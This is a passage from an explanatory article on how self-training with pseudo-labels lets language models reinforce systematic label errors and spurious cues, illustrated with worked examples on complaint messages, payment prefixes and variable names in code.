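# How language models reinforce label noise and spurious correlations when they train on their own pseudo-labels

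## How a model trains on labels it has written itself

Self-training is a way to use unlabelled data. A model predicts a label for each example, and its developers then train the model, or a successor to it, on those predictions as if they were correct. These predicted labels are called pseudo-labels. A gold label is one that competent people or an independent procedure have checked. Pseudo-labels are attractive because they save money. Someone has to read a document to label it, and medical records or patents require an expert, while unlabelled text is nearly free. Language models have made self-training even easier because they can produce a plausible label for almost any text with little preparation.

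The weakness of the basic procedure is that it does not check the labels. The model trains on its wrong predictions in the same way as its right ones, which can make it more confident in its mistakes. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) discusses this tendency as confirmation bias. Whether it occurs depends a good deal on the kind of mistake.

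### One round of self-training

Suppose a company wants to sort customer messages into complaints and everything else. Its staff have labelled 200 messages by hand, and another 50,000 sit unlabelled in an archive. The 200 hand-made labels are the seed labels. One round then goes like this:

1. Developers train a first model, the seed model, on the 200 labelled messages.
2. The seed model assigns each archived message a probability of being a complaint and a probability of being something else. The likelier class becomes the pseudo-label, and its probability serves as the model's confidence.
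3. The developers set a confidence threshold, say 0.95, and put aside every message whose pseudo-label falls below it.
4. They train a model on the 200 seed labels together with the pseudo-labels that passed.
5. The new model labels the archive afresh, and the next round begins.

*Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (Shi, 2025) uses the standard terms "teacher" for the model that writes the labels and "student" for the model that trains on them. At the end of a round, the student becomes the next teacher.

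Step 5 varies between versions of the method. *Self-Training*, a survey by Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), describes a version in which an example leaves the unlabelled pool once it has a pseudo-label, so an early mistake stays in the training set for good. In Shi's version, the new teacher predicts all the labels again, so an early mistake could be corrected, although the new teacher has just trained on it.

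Step 3 is meant to keep out bad labels and to stop the retrained classifier from simply performing like the seed model, which Amini and colleagues say would happen if the seed model labelled the whole archive at once. The threshold is hard to set. A low one admits more wrong labels, while a very high one relies heavily on the model's confidence, which may be skewed when the seed set is small. The best setting can also change from one round to the next.

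Two numbers describe the result of a threshold: purity, the share of kept labels that are correct, and coverage, the share of all examples that are kept. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (2026), a language model labelled 64 training problems by sampling eight answers to each and keeping the most common one if enough of them agreed. Coverage was 94.0% and purity was 86.7%, so about one problem in eight went into training with a wrong label.

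### The loss on pseudo-labels

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, its weights, so as to reduce a quantity called the loss. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, give the usual loss for pseudo-labelled data, which in slightly simplified notation is:

pseudo-label loss = (1/N) Σᵢ keepᵢ · (−log qᵢ(ŷᵢ))

Here N is the number of unlabelled examples in the batch, qᵢ is the set of probabilities the model gives to the classes for example i, and the pseudo-label ŷᵢ is the class with the highest probability. The factor keepᵢ is 1 if that probability reaches the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Developers multiply the whole expression by a weight λ and add the result to the ordinary loss on the seed labels.

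With τ at 0.95, a message that the model rates 80% likely to be a complaint adds nothing to the loss. A message rated 97% likely adds −log 0.97, or about 0.03, and training reduces this by pushing the 97% closer to 100%. The formula doesn't include the correct label, so the push is the same even if the message is a thank-you note.

Sohn and colleagues worked with images. In their method, the model writes a pseudo-label for a lightly altered picture and must then predict the same label from a heavily distorted copy. They used a confidence threshold of 0.95 on every dataset but one. They note that few predictions exceed this threshold early in training and more do later, so the model trains on easier examples first without a planned schedule. Arazo and colleagues instead keep the full set of probabilities as a "soft" label, which they found worked better than a "hard" label that names a single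 class.

### From 1965 to language models

Researchers commonly trace the method to a 1965 paper by Scudder, and *Self-Tuning for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) also credits Yarowsky's work of 1995. A related method, co-training, uses two classifiers that see different features of the same example and take turns labelling for each other. The name most people now use, pseudo-labelling, comes from Lee's *Pseudo-Label* (2013), which brought the idea to deep neural networks. Lee recomputed the pseudo-labels at every update of the weights and gave them no influence early in training, then raised it gradually. His formula has no confidence threshold, though later authors often describe the technique as if it did. On handwritten digits with only 100 gold labels, pseudo-labels cut the error rate from 21.89% to 16.15%. On the harder images of the CIFAR-10 collection,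 with 250 of them labelled, Sohn and colleagues measured an error rate of 49.78% for plain pseudo-labelling and 5.07% for FixMatch. By 2022 researchers were applying the same loop to large language models, where it now takes three forms.

### Fine-tuning, prompting and reinforcement learning

The most direct form is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, had a Google model with 540 billion parameters write 32 worked solutions to each question in a training set. They took the most frequent final answer as the label (a majority-vote label), kept every solution that reached it, and fine-tuned the same model on those solutions. Accuracy with majority voting at test time rose from 74.4% to 82.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This was a single round of training, so the result cannot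 show what happens to errors over several rounds. It also depended on answers with more votes being right more often, as they were on GSM8K's training questions.

*Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) did repeat the loop, and accuracy fell. A small model that reads images and text wrote seven chains of reasoning per example, trained on the consensus answers that passed a threshold of 0.5, relabelled the data and trained again. The researchers suspect that the seven chains were nearly identical, so the vote mostly repeated the model's own biases, and errors grew with each iteration. That explanation is reasonable, but they inferred it rather than measuring it.

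A second form of self-training leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model instead learns the task from worked examples in its prompt, which can carry pseudo-labels. In *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations*, Gu, Zou and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 16 gold examples and had each model label a large pool and state its confidence. They then put the labels above the 90th percentile of confidence back into the prompt. On some tasks, performance peaked at about 1,000 of these examples or more. Much of the benefit came from filtering. Without it, the method did worse than the 16 gold examples alone in 20 of 32 settings. With no gold examples, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at sorting bank customers' queries still rose from 61.5% to 78.0%, although this slightly overstates the gain because the paper reports the best-performing number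 of examples for each task.

This first version labels the pool in one pass. Gu and colleagues also built an iterative version, which adds each batch of new labels to the prompt used to label the next batch. It improved results on classification tasks by up to 6.8%. They had to pick at least half of each batch for variety, because when they picked only messages similar to ones already labelled, the examples became homogeneous and the predictions biased. They compare this to confirmation bias in ordinary self-training. *MAPLE* (2025), another method of this type, saves effort by labelling only the examples likely to influence the answers most.

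The remaining form is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases the reward on the model's own answers. The model generates 64 answers to a question, and the most frequent one becomes the label. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches that label and 0 if it does not, and the update uses 32 of the samples. The updated model then produces the answers for the next vote, so the labels are regenerated throughout training. *TTRL* trained directly on the test questions, without their answers, and the score of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same model's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

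The trained models scored higher than the majority vote of the model they started from, so imitating that first vote can't explain all of the gains. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses essentially the same scheme, which it calls self-rewarded training, and argues that the labels can keep improving as long as the vote is more accurate than a single answer. But a wrong answer that wins the vote also earns the reward, and its share of the vote can then grow from round to round, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates.

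### When a different model writes the labels

Much of what researchers know about pseudo-labels comes not from self-training but from set-ups close to distillation, in which one model writes the labels and another trains on them. *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (2026), for example, uses two language models to match garbled payment descriptions to shop names, and accepts a label only when both models are confident and agree. Purity was more than two percentage points higher than for either model alone at the same thresholds, but coverage was lower. The labels are meant for a separate student model that nobody had yet trained, so the paper measures the quality of the labels but not their effect on a student.

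This difference matters for claims about reinforcement because a model that trains on its own labels learns its errors in one round and repeats them in the labels for the next, whereas a fixed teacher passes its errors to the student once and does not change. A separate student may also lack the biases that caused the teacher's errors, and so may not learn some of them.

Some designs combine teacher-student training with self-training. *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (Asano, Kozuno and Baba, 2025) uses a language model to label the data only at the start. A separate classifier trains on those labels, using a loss designed to tolerate errors, then relabels all the data and trains again. From the second round on, the classifier is self-training.

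### Random noise, systematic noise and shortcuts

Suppose the company's model mislabels one message in twenty, and the errors are unrelated to what the messages say. These errors are random noise, so there is no rule behind them to learn.

Now suppose the model labels every sarcastic "thanks a lot" as a non-complaint. The overall error rate might be no higher, but this noise is systematic: the errors recur on a recognisable kind of message, so a student can learn to reproduce them. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for majority votes. Drawing more answers helps when the vote is wrong because of chance in the sampling, but not when the model's most likely answer is itself wrong. (Even the chance errors are not quite like random noise, since they are more common on questions where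 the model is undecided.) *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its own check, which measures whether a model agrees with itself and therefore misses consistent errors.

A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the intended rule. Suppose most complaints in the archive came through a web form that puts "Ref:" at the front of each message. A model can then identify complaints by looking for "Ref:", whether or not the customer is unhappy. Every label it trained on may be correct, but when it labels new data, it will mark every cheerful message from the same form as a complaint, which adds systematic noise to the new labels.

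Seed labels often cannot prevent this, because they fit both rules equally well. The term for this is aliased supervision.

| Message | Intended rule: is the customer unhappy? | Other rule: does it start with "Ref:"? | Gold label in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ref: my parcel never arrived | complaint | complaint | complaint |
| Are you open on Sundays? | other | other | other |
| Ref: you charged me twice | complaint | complaint | complaint |
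| Ref: thanks for the quick refund (new) | other | complaint | none |

A model that follows either rule gets the three training messages right, and a thousand more messages like them would not distinguish the rules. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a paper about attempts to tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, calls this complete agreement "perfect aliasing". The two rules give different labels only for the fourth message, the thank-you note, and in self-training the model labels that message itself. If the seed model happened to learn the "Ref:" rule, it marks the note as a complaint, perhaps with high confidence, and the note joins the training set. The labels, which had fit both rules equally well, now favour the wrong one.

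## Which labelling mistakes fade and which are reinforced

One wrong label seldom does much harm, because a classifier learns from many similar examples and, roughly speaking, gives each kind of example its most common label. Wrong labels therefore do more damage when they are concentrated in one kind of message than when they are scattered across the whole archive.

### Why random errors cancel out

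Take the company's archive again and look at one kind of message, say those that mention a late parcel. Let p be the true share of complaints among them, and suppose each label has the same chance r of coming out wrong, whatever the message says. A message can then end up with the label "complaint" in two ways: it is a complaint and kept its label, or it isn't one and its label flipped. The share labelled "complaint" is

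p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = (1 − 2r)p + r

If p is 0.9 and r is 0.2, this comes to 0.74. Subtracting one half gives the general rule:

noisy share − ½ = (1 − 2r)(p − ½)

As long as r is below one half, the factor 1 − 2r is positive, so the noisy share lies on the same side of one half as the true share. A model that has learned the noisy shares therefore makes the same decisions as one trained on correct labels, but with less confidence. With one label in five wrong, it still classes a late-parcel message as a complaint, with 74% confidence instead of 90%. When r is exactly one half, every share becomes 0.5, and the labels no longer help the model tell the classes apart. When r is above one half, the factor is negative, and the model learns the opposite of the correct labels.

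With more than two classes, random noise does even less harm, provided the wrong labels spread evenly. Suppose there are twelve topics and 20% of the labels on messages about passwords are wrong. Each wrong topic then gets less than 2% of the labels on these messages, while the right topic gets 80%. The right topic would remain the most common label until about 92% of the labels were wrong. But if all the wrong labels go to a single other topic, the right one remains the most common only until half the labels are wrong, as with two classes.

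This reasoning assumes plenty of examples and a model that learns the shares instead of memorising individual labels. Real fine-tuning can fall short on both. Li and Sen (2026), in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, deliberately flipped labels on Yelp reviews, which are either positive or negative, and trained three language models on them for one round. With 20% of the labels flipped, the models lost between 0.6 and 3.7 points of accuracy. With 40% flipped, GPT-2 fell from 91.3% to 75.5%, and the smallest version of Qwen2 fell from 94.4% to 57.7%, which is not much better than guessing. By the formula, neither should have lost anything, since 60% of the labels were still right. (Llama-2 did slightly better with 30% flipped than with clean labels, so single scores in this experiment deserve some caution.)

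Memorisation is a plausible reason for the gap. Li and Sen cite earlier work in which neural networks learned clean patterns first and memorised wrong labels later, which is a reason to stop training early.

### When the mistake is the best fit

The formula uses one error rate for all messages, but it also works for each kind of message separately, which shows how systematic noise differs. Suppose the labeller marks every sarcastic "thanks a lot" as a non-complaint, when all of them are complaints. Within this group p and r are both 1, so the formula gives a noisy share of 0, and the loss is lowest when the model predicts 0. A perfect learner with unlimited data would reproduce the mistake, and more data of the same kind would only make it more confident. If sarcastic thanks make up 2% of the archive, the labels as a whole can still be 98% correct, so the overall error rate gives little warning.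 The same can happen when the errors are concentrated in one cluster of a graph.

Between these extremes, each round works like a majority vote within each kind of message. If the labeller gets 40% of the sarcastic messages wrong, a model that can recognise sarcasm will tend to label all of them correctly in the next round. If the labeller gets 60% wrong, the model will tend to label all of them incorrectly. A model that cannot tell sarcastic thanks from sincere thanks will treat them as one kind and give them all the label of the larger group.

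This is a particular problem for self-training. A model that gives each message its most likely class labels similar messages in similar ways, so its errors are rarely random. They come in groups that the model can recognise, because they result from how it already tells messages apart.

### What language models get wrong

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, offer some of the most direct evidence on how close real language models' labelling errors are to either extreme, although the labeller and the trained model differ and there is only one round. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote 2,818 short messages, each meant to fit a given answer, such as the department that should handle it. The same model then picked an answer for each message without being shown the intended one, and Khan and Misri kept the message only if the two answers matched.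 This check cannot catch an error that the model makes both times. They trained a much smaller model, Laya, to choose among the options, and tested it on 1,065 further messages from the same source.

They then replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones. In one version, each wrong label was chosen at random from the other options. In the other, it was always the option that models trained on clean labels tended to confuse with the right one, so login questions, for example, were labelled as password questions.

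| Training labels replaced | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | +6.6 points |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% | −4.6 points |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% | −12.3 points |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% | −24.3 points |
| 20%, with the usual confusion | 79.4% | −7.2 points |

Replacing 10% of the labels at random made no detectable difference, though the margin of error allows for a loss of up to 1.7 points. At 20%, random labels lowered the score by 3.4 points and confusable ones by 7.4. Khan and Misri estimated that with 20% random errors, the 2,818 messages were about as useful as 1,100 clean ones, and with 20% confusable errors, about as useful as 455. The noise did more harm when there was less data. With half the messages, 20% random errors lowered the score by 5.6 points instead of 3.4.

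The confusable version is still not fully systematic, because chance decided which login questions got the wrong label, and 80% of them kept the right one. The errors did harm because they all gave the same wrong label, which reduced the right label's lead. Khan and Misri had enough compute to train a simple word-counting classifier at every noise level, including those where that lead was narrower. It lost 35.1 points with 40% confusable errors, against 19.5 points with 40% random ones.

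The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because each noisy result comes from a single training run. The confusable labels were also both concentrated and plausible, and no run separated the effects of these two properties. Khan and Misri chose the confusable options by looking at errors on the test messages, which may exaggerate the harm.

To see which kind of noise real errors resemble, Khan and Misri had a language model from another family label the test messages. Its labels differed from the existing ones on 37 messages, or 3.5%. On questions with a list of options, the new label was the confusable option in 16 of the 33 disagreements, compared with about nine expected from random choice. The number falls to 11 if all the disputed messages are ignored when working out which options are confusable. This is weak evidence that the disagreements lean towards systematic noise. They estimate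 that errors at a rate of 3.5% would lead to a loss of 0.1 points if the errors were random and 1.3 points if they were confusable.

Disagreement between two models shows only the errors they do not share. If both read sarcasm literally, they agree and the mistake stays hidden. Such shared errors would matter most over several rounds. Work on other models suggests that artificial noise makes the problem look easier than it is. Li and Sen cite a study in which BERT, an older language model, coped well with artificial label errors but did much worse with realistic ones that depended on the content of the example.

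### How a mistake gains confidence

Models trained on noisy labels became less confident, and their average confidence ended up below their accuracy (last column of the table). The formula implies such a drop, since it turns 90% into 74%. Part of the drop may also come from Laya's training procedure, which adjusts the model's confidence using a sample of the training labels that was also noisy. In self-training, confidence tends to rise instead.

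Suppose the company's model gives a sarcastic message a 96% chance of being a non-complaint. This passes the threshold of 0.95, so the message gets the hard label "non-complaint", and training on that label pushes the probability towards 100%. With two classes, the push on the model's score is proportional to the difference between the target and the prediction, here 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. With a soft label, the target would be 0.96, so the push would be zero.

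The push also affects similar messages, because they share many of the same words and so rely on many of the same weights. A second sarcastic message, which the model had rated at 93% and left out, may now reach 96%, enter the training set in the next round with the same wrong label, and raise the model's confidence in that label for a third. A scattered error isn't reinforced in this way. If the model marks one ordinary late-parcel complaint as a non-complaint, hundreds of similar messages with correct labels push the other way.

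This is the process behind confirmation bias, and Arazo and colleagues add that a model in this state tends to resist change. They trained an image classifier on its own pseudo-labels, which they updated after every pass through the data. With 4,000 gold labels on CIFAR-10, plain pseudo-labelling gave an error rate of 11.40%. They reduced this to 7.16% with mixup, which trains on blends of two pictures and of their labels, so the target for any class is rarely 100%. With only 500 gold labels, mixup alone left an error rate of 32.10%. A batch of 100 pictures then contained about one gold label, so they set a minimum number of gold labels for every batch.

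Arazo and colleagues' plain version already used soft labels, which shows that soft labels do not correct a mistake, though they can keep it from growing. The loss also contained a term that pushed the network to put its probability on a single class, which would have undone some of the softening. They measured the final error, not the network's confidence in particular mistakes over time, so the step-by-step account above is an inference from how the loss works.

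### Why a model can improve on its own labels

Self-training changes nothing when a model trains on its own soft labels with no selection and no penalty on large weights. As Takahashi (2026) points out in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, the old weights already reproduce every label perfectly, so the loss cannot go any lower and the model keeps its mistakes. Any improvement has to come from something the developers add to this setup.

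Takahashi studied a simple case in which a classifier separates two round clouds of points with a flat boundary. The classifier trains on gold labels only at the start, then labels a fresh batch of points in each round. With few rounds, the best approach was to keep only confident labels, make them nearly hard and change the model a lot each time. With many rounds, soft labels and very small changes worked better.

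The reason for the second result is similar to the reason why random errors cancel. Let M measure how well the boundary's direction matches the ideal one, from 0 for useless to 1 for perfect. In each round, M grows by roughly

c · M(1 − M)

where c is proportional to the size of the update. The random errors of a batch contribute only in proportion to the square of that size. If the updates are a tenth as large, the useful part of each one shrinks to a tenth and the noise to a hundredth, so over many rounds the useful part adds up and the noise hardly does. The growth stops only at 0 or 1. A first model that is even slightly better than chance therefore moves towards the ideal direction, provided c is positive, which Takahashi assumes.

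Mistakes do fade under self-training in this example, but the conditions are favourable. The two clouds differ only in the direction that separates the true classes, so the model has no other pattern to learn, whereas real text contains many, including shortcuts. Takahashi also chose the settings that gave the lowest true error, which a developer without gold labels could not do. The calculation uses a method from physics that is not fully rigorous, though its results agreed well with simulations.

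Even in this favourable setting, a systematic error remained when one class was much larger than the other, and self-training did clearly worse than training on true labels. The penalty shrinks the classifier's weights each round but not its offset, the constant that tilts all decisions towards one class. Over time, the offset can outweigh what the classifier has learned about the examples. Takahashi largely solved this by fixing the offset at its first value and moving gradually from soft to hard labels. With these changes, the classifier did nearly as well as one trained on true labels, even when one class made up only 20% of the data.

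### Experiments over several rounds

Most studies of language models stop after one round, but a few have gone further, with very different results.

In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) had a Qwen3 model classify a set of examples with its reasoning switched on, then trained the same model to give those answers immediately, as a single token. They repeated this process five times, and the model improved in every round. It came close to the performance of a model trained on gold labels, without using any in its own training. The improvement could continue across rounds because training on immediate answers also improved the answers the model gave after reasoning, which became the next round's labels.

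In *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media*, Melnyk, Dolny and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort tweets by US senators into problems, solutions and everything else, starting from 3,467 tweets with human labels. In each round, the model labelled the remaining 1.68 million tweets, and its most confident labels joined the training set permanently. They then lowered the confidence threshold in steps towards 0.7. The best model came from the second round, when the training set included only 192 pseudo-labels. Its accuracy was 81.6%, compared with about 79% to 80% for the same type of model trained on human labels alone. Later models were slightly worse, but the paper does not give their scores. Melnyk and colleagues suspect that less confident labels brought in more errors, which is reasonable, though they did not check the pseudo-labels.

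Melnyk and colleagues noticed a skew in the pseudo-labels. At the second iteration, the model's average confidence was 0.94 for problem tweets and 0.87 for the "everything else" class. In an early batch of pseudo-labels, 58% were problems and 10% were everything else, compared with 39% and 40% in the human labels. They attributed the skew to the model being more confident about common classes, but their own counts do not support that, since problems were not the more common class. Whatever the cause, using a single threshold for all classes turned a difference in confidence into a distorted training set. The skew became smaller in later rounds, and they also gave rarer classes more weight in the loss.

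In *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models*, self-training reduced the accuracy of the small model discussed in the previous section, from 75.1% to 66.5%. The amount of unlabelled data made a large difference. Accuracy rose to 78.5% with 1,000 product listings, but was 75.5% with 2,000 and 66% with 5,000. More data should have helped to cancel random errors, so the decline suggests that many of the errors were systematic, although the experiment did not sort them by type.

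Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, also measured a decline over successive rounds. In each of three rounds, two OLMo-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, generated a billion tokens of text, and each was trained on its own output. When the models generated text without a prompt, the smaller one's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to 59.5, 58.9 and then 58.6, and the larger one's fell from 65.3 to 63.6. Filtering the text by how predictable it was to the model returned the smaller model's score to 59.9 at best, which prevented the first round's loss but produced no gain. Training on the same amount of real text from another collection raised the smaller model's score to 60.6 and left the larger one's at 65.3, so the training settings probably didn't cause the decline.

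The smaller model's writing got worse over the rounds. When GPT-4o compared it with real training text, it rated the real text as better 86% of the time in the first round and 98% in the third. This experiment is only loosely related to labelling, because the models were writing freely and there was no correct answer for a pseudo-label to match.

### What might explain the difference

| Experiment | Source of the training material | Gold labels in each round | Result |
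|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and Roger | Answers after reasoning, used to train immediate answers | No | Rose for five rounds |
| Melnyk and colleagues | The classifier's own confident predictions | Yes, about 95% of the data at the peak | Peaked at the second iteration |
| *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes* | The most common of seven answers, with the reasoning behind it | No | Fell |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Free text from the model itself | No | Fell for three rounds |

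Gold labels do not explain the pattern. The most successful experiment had none, and the tweet classifier got slightly worse even with thousands of them, although the gold labels may have kept the decline small. Model size does not explain it either, since the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 also got worse.

A more promising explanation is that self-training works when the model uses a better method to label than it normally uses to answer. Martin and Roger's model was more accurate with reasoning than without, so training on labels made with reasoning could improve its immediate answers. The tweet classifier labelled and answered in the same way, and OLMo-2 simply continued to write. Nakamura and colleagues make the related argument that the gains from successful self-training come from the knowledge people build into the procedure. But Martin and Roger did not test what happens when the same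 model labels without reasoning. A better labelling method may be necessary, but it was not enough for the product model, which also reasoned before answering and took a vote over seven attempts.

The product experiment used the same kind of majority labels in two ways. In ordinary self-training, the model learned to imitate reasoning that led to the majority answer. With direct preference optimisation, it learned to prefer such reasoning over reasoning that led to a different answer. Direct preference optimisation raised accuracy from 75.1% to 85.7%, and more unlabelled data helped instead of hurting. So wrong labels alone cannot explain the decline, and the training method must have played a large part.

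One likely reason is that preference training needs two different answers to compare. When all seven attempts agreed, there was no pair, so the model did not train on that example. Ordinary self-training did use these unanimous examples, including those the model consistently got wrong, and made the model more confident in its answers. The preference method also compares the model with a fixed earlier version of itself, which discourages large changes. Nobody has tested which of these two differences mattered more.

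None of these four experiments followed individual mistakes from one round to the next. The claim that particular errors spread is inferred from scores that show only whether the models got better or worse. A simple, direct test would be to sort the wrong labels from the first round by kind and count how many of each are still there in the fifth.

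## How a common prefix or generic identifier becomes a rule

The seed labels in the "Ref:" example contained no exceptions to the shortcut, but a model can come to rely mainly on a shortcut even when the seed labels contain many exceptions. Whether it does depends on which pseudo-labels are wrong and which ones the developers discard.

### A worked example with payment records

Suppose a bank wants to sort card payments by type of shop, using short text descriptions like those in the merchant-matching study in the first section. Every shop that uses a certain payment processor has the prefix "PZ*" before its name. Staff have labelled 100 prefixed records, and 80 of them are cafés, perhaps because the processor signed up cafés first. Another 1,000 prefixed records are unlabelled, and only 500 of these are cafés.

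A model trains on the seed labels and then labels the archive, and the bank keeps the labels that pass a confidence threshold. Suppose the result is as follows:

| Shops in the archive | Number | Model's label | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cafés | 500 | café | yes |
| Other shops with uninformative names ("PZ*MARLOWS") | 300 | café | yes |
| Other shops with clear names ("PZ*KEENE HARDWARE") | 100 | other | yes |
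| Other shops whose names only hint at their trade | 100 | uncertain | no |

The bank keeps 900 labels, of which 600 are correct, so coverage is 90% and purity is 66.7%. With the seed labels added, the next training set contains 1,000 prefixed records, 880 of them labeled "café". The café share among prefixed records has risen from 80% to 88%, although only 58% of these shops really are cafés.

This outcome depends on four conditions, the first of which is that the cue is frequent. The prefix appears on all 100 seed records, while a word like "hardware" might appear on one or two, so the model has much more evidence about the prefix than about most names.

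The intended signal also has to be weak. A shop called Marlow's could sell anything, and if the name gives no information, the best guess is the most common class among records with the prefix.

Next, the cue has to make the model confident enough for the pseudo-label to pass the threshold. A model that had learned the exact proportions in the seed labels would give "PZ*MARLOWS" an 80% probability of being a café, which is too low for a 95% threshold. The 300 wrong labels pass only if the threshold is lower than 80% or the model is more confident than the seed labels justify.

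Finally, selection has to remove counterexamples. The 100 dropped records all belong to shops that are not cafés and whose names offer some evidence of this. With correct labels, they would have helped the model learn that the prefix is not enough. Some alternative outcomes show how much this matters:

| What happens to the 500 other shops | Café share among prefixed training records |
|---|---|
| All get the correct label | 52.7% |
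| 300 get the label "café" and 200 the correct one | 80.0% |
| 300 get the label "café", 100 the correct one, and 100 drop out | 88.0% |
| 100 get the correct label and 400 drop out | 82.9% |

Correct labels would have brought the café share down to about half. The 300 wrong labels keep it at 80%, and the rest of the rise comes from dropping 100 records. In the last row, the share rises even though every pseudo-label is correct, because cafés pass the threshold more easily than other shops. A bank that checked only purity would miss this increase.

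The higher share makes it harder for other evidence to outweigh the prefix in the next round. As a rough approximation, we can treat the prefix and the name as independent evidence. A café share of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a café, and 88% means about 7.3 to 1. If a shop that isn't a café has a word in its name that is five times as common among other shops as among cafés, the odds are at first 4 to 5, or a 44% chance of a café, so the model favours the right label. After one round the odds are 7.3 to 5, or 59%, and the model favours the wrong label.

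The change is even larger for shops with uninformative names, because all the pseudo-labels the bank kept for them are "café". Any exceptions in this group can only come from the 20 seed records of other shops.

### Frequent names in code

Models that guess variable names in computer code can choose a common name over the right one. When companies ship a program as machine code, they often strip out the names of its variables, and security researchers use models to recover them. In *Symbol Preference Aware Generative Models for Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined a mistake by an earlier model called VarBERT. The program sent data over a network, and its author had named one variable "packet". VarBERT called it "buffer", a generic name for any block of memory.

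Xu and colleagues traced the mistake to the training data. The program used the variable with memset, a standard function that fills a block of memory. In the training data, "buffer" appeared with memset more than 500 times and "packet" only 25 times. "Packet" fit the surrounding network code better, but VarBERT predicted the more common name.

Names in code are usually distributed unevenly. More than half of the names in VarBERT's data occurred only once, while the most common one occurred about 50,000 times. VarBERT's precision was 31.8% overall, but only 13.5% for names that were rare in training. Part of this gap is due to a bias towards common names, but rare names are also harder to learn. The bias arose in a single round of training on gold labels, which came from the original source code. If VarBERT had labelled new programs to train its successor, common names such as "buffer" would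 presumably have become more common still.

Function names often have prefixes like "PZ*". Artuso, Di Luna and colleagues (2019), in *In Nomine Function*, collected nearly nine million functions from Ubuntu software and found that many names contained an abbreviation for the library they came from, such as "gl" for the graphics library OpenGL or "gsl" for the GNU Scientific Library. These abbreviations identify the library but give little information about what the function does. They removed the abbreviations before training by keeping only words that appeared in many software packages, which left a vocabulary of 1,064 words. Their work therefore shows that uninformative prefixes are common in real data, but it does not measure the harm they do. The same filter would not remove the café prefix, because a processor's prefix appears on the records of many shops.

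Models for ordinary text also rely heavily on words that often appear with a particular label. *Less Learn Shortcut* (2022) calls these "biased words" and reports that they contributed significantly more to a model's predictions than random words did, and that they led models to assign the wrong labels.

### When names outweigh the content

In the café example, the model relies on the misleading prefix because the shop's name is uninformative. The outcome is less obvious when the intended signal is clear but there is also a misleading cue. Code is useful for testing this because renaming a variable throughout a program doesn't change what the program does.

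Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) changed the names in programs for a set of tests called Face/Off. One version of each program used placeholders such as "var0", and another used names from an unrelated program. They then showed models the code with two descriptions, one of the program itself and one of the program that had supplied the misleading names, and asked which description fitted the code. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

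| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Placeholders made almost no difference to the scores of three of the four models, so the rest of the code must have contained enough information to choose correctly. Misleading names still lowered those scores by 20 to 25 points. A cue can evidently outweigh the intended signal even when that signal is sufficient by itself. These are older models, and the effect may be smaller in current ones.

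Shen and colleagues also took a half-finished program that measured how far numbers lie from their average and gave it names from a program that counts odd and even numbers. GPT-3.5-turbo finished it by counting odd and even numbers. Warning models that names might be unreliable, or showing them examples, reduced the influence of names in some cases but did not eliminate it.

Names mattered much less in another test, where the task was to predict a variable's type, such as text or a whole number. Shen and colleagues selected 317 variables whose type was clear from the surrounding code. Changing a variable's name changed accuracy by −3.2 to +2.2 points, with no consistent direction. They conclude that names have less influence when the answer is easy to find nearby. That would fit the café example, in which "KEENE HARDWARE" outweighs the prefix and "MARLOWS" does not. But this test changed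 only one name per program, while the other changed many, so the number of misleading cues may explain part of the difference.

Evidence from databases is weaker. In *Schema Matching with Large Language Models*, Parciak, Vandevoort and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to match the columns of a hospital database to those of a standard format, based on the columns' names and descriptions. Of 1,839 possible pairs, 49 were correct. A simple program that compared only the spelling of the names found 19 of the 49, along with 58 wrong pairs, so names are a useful but unreliable cue here. They noticed that a model sometimes matched two columns because of their names and ignored the descriptions. For instance, it readily matched columns that both contained the time of an event, even when the events were clearly different. They mention this as an informal observation and do not say how often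 it happened.

### Confidence that comes from the cue

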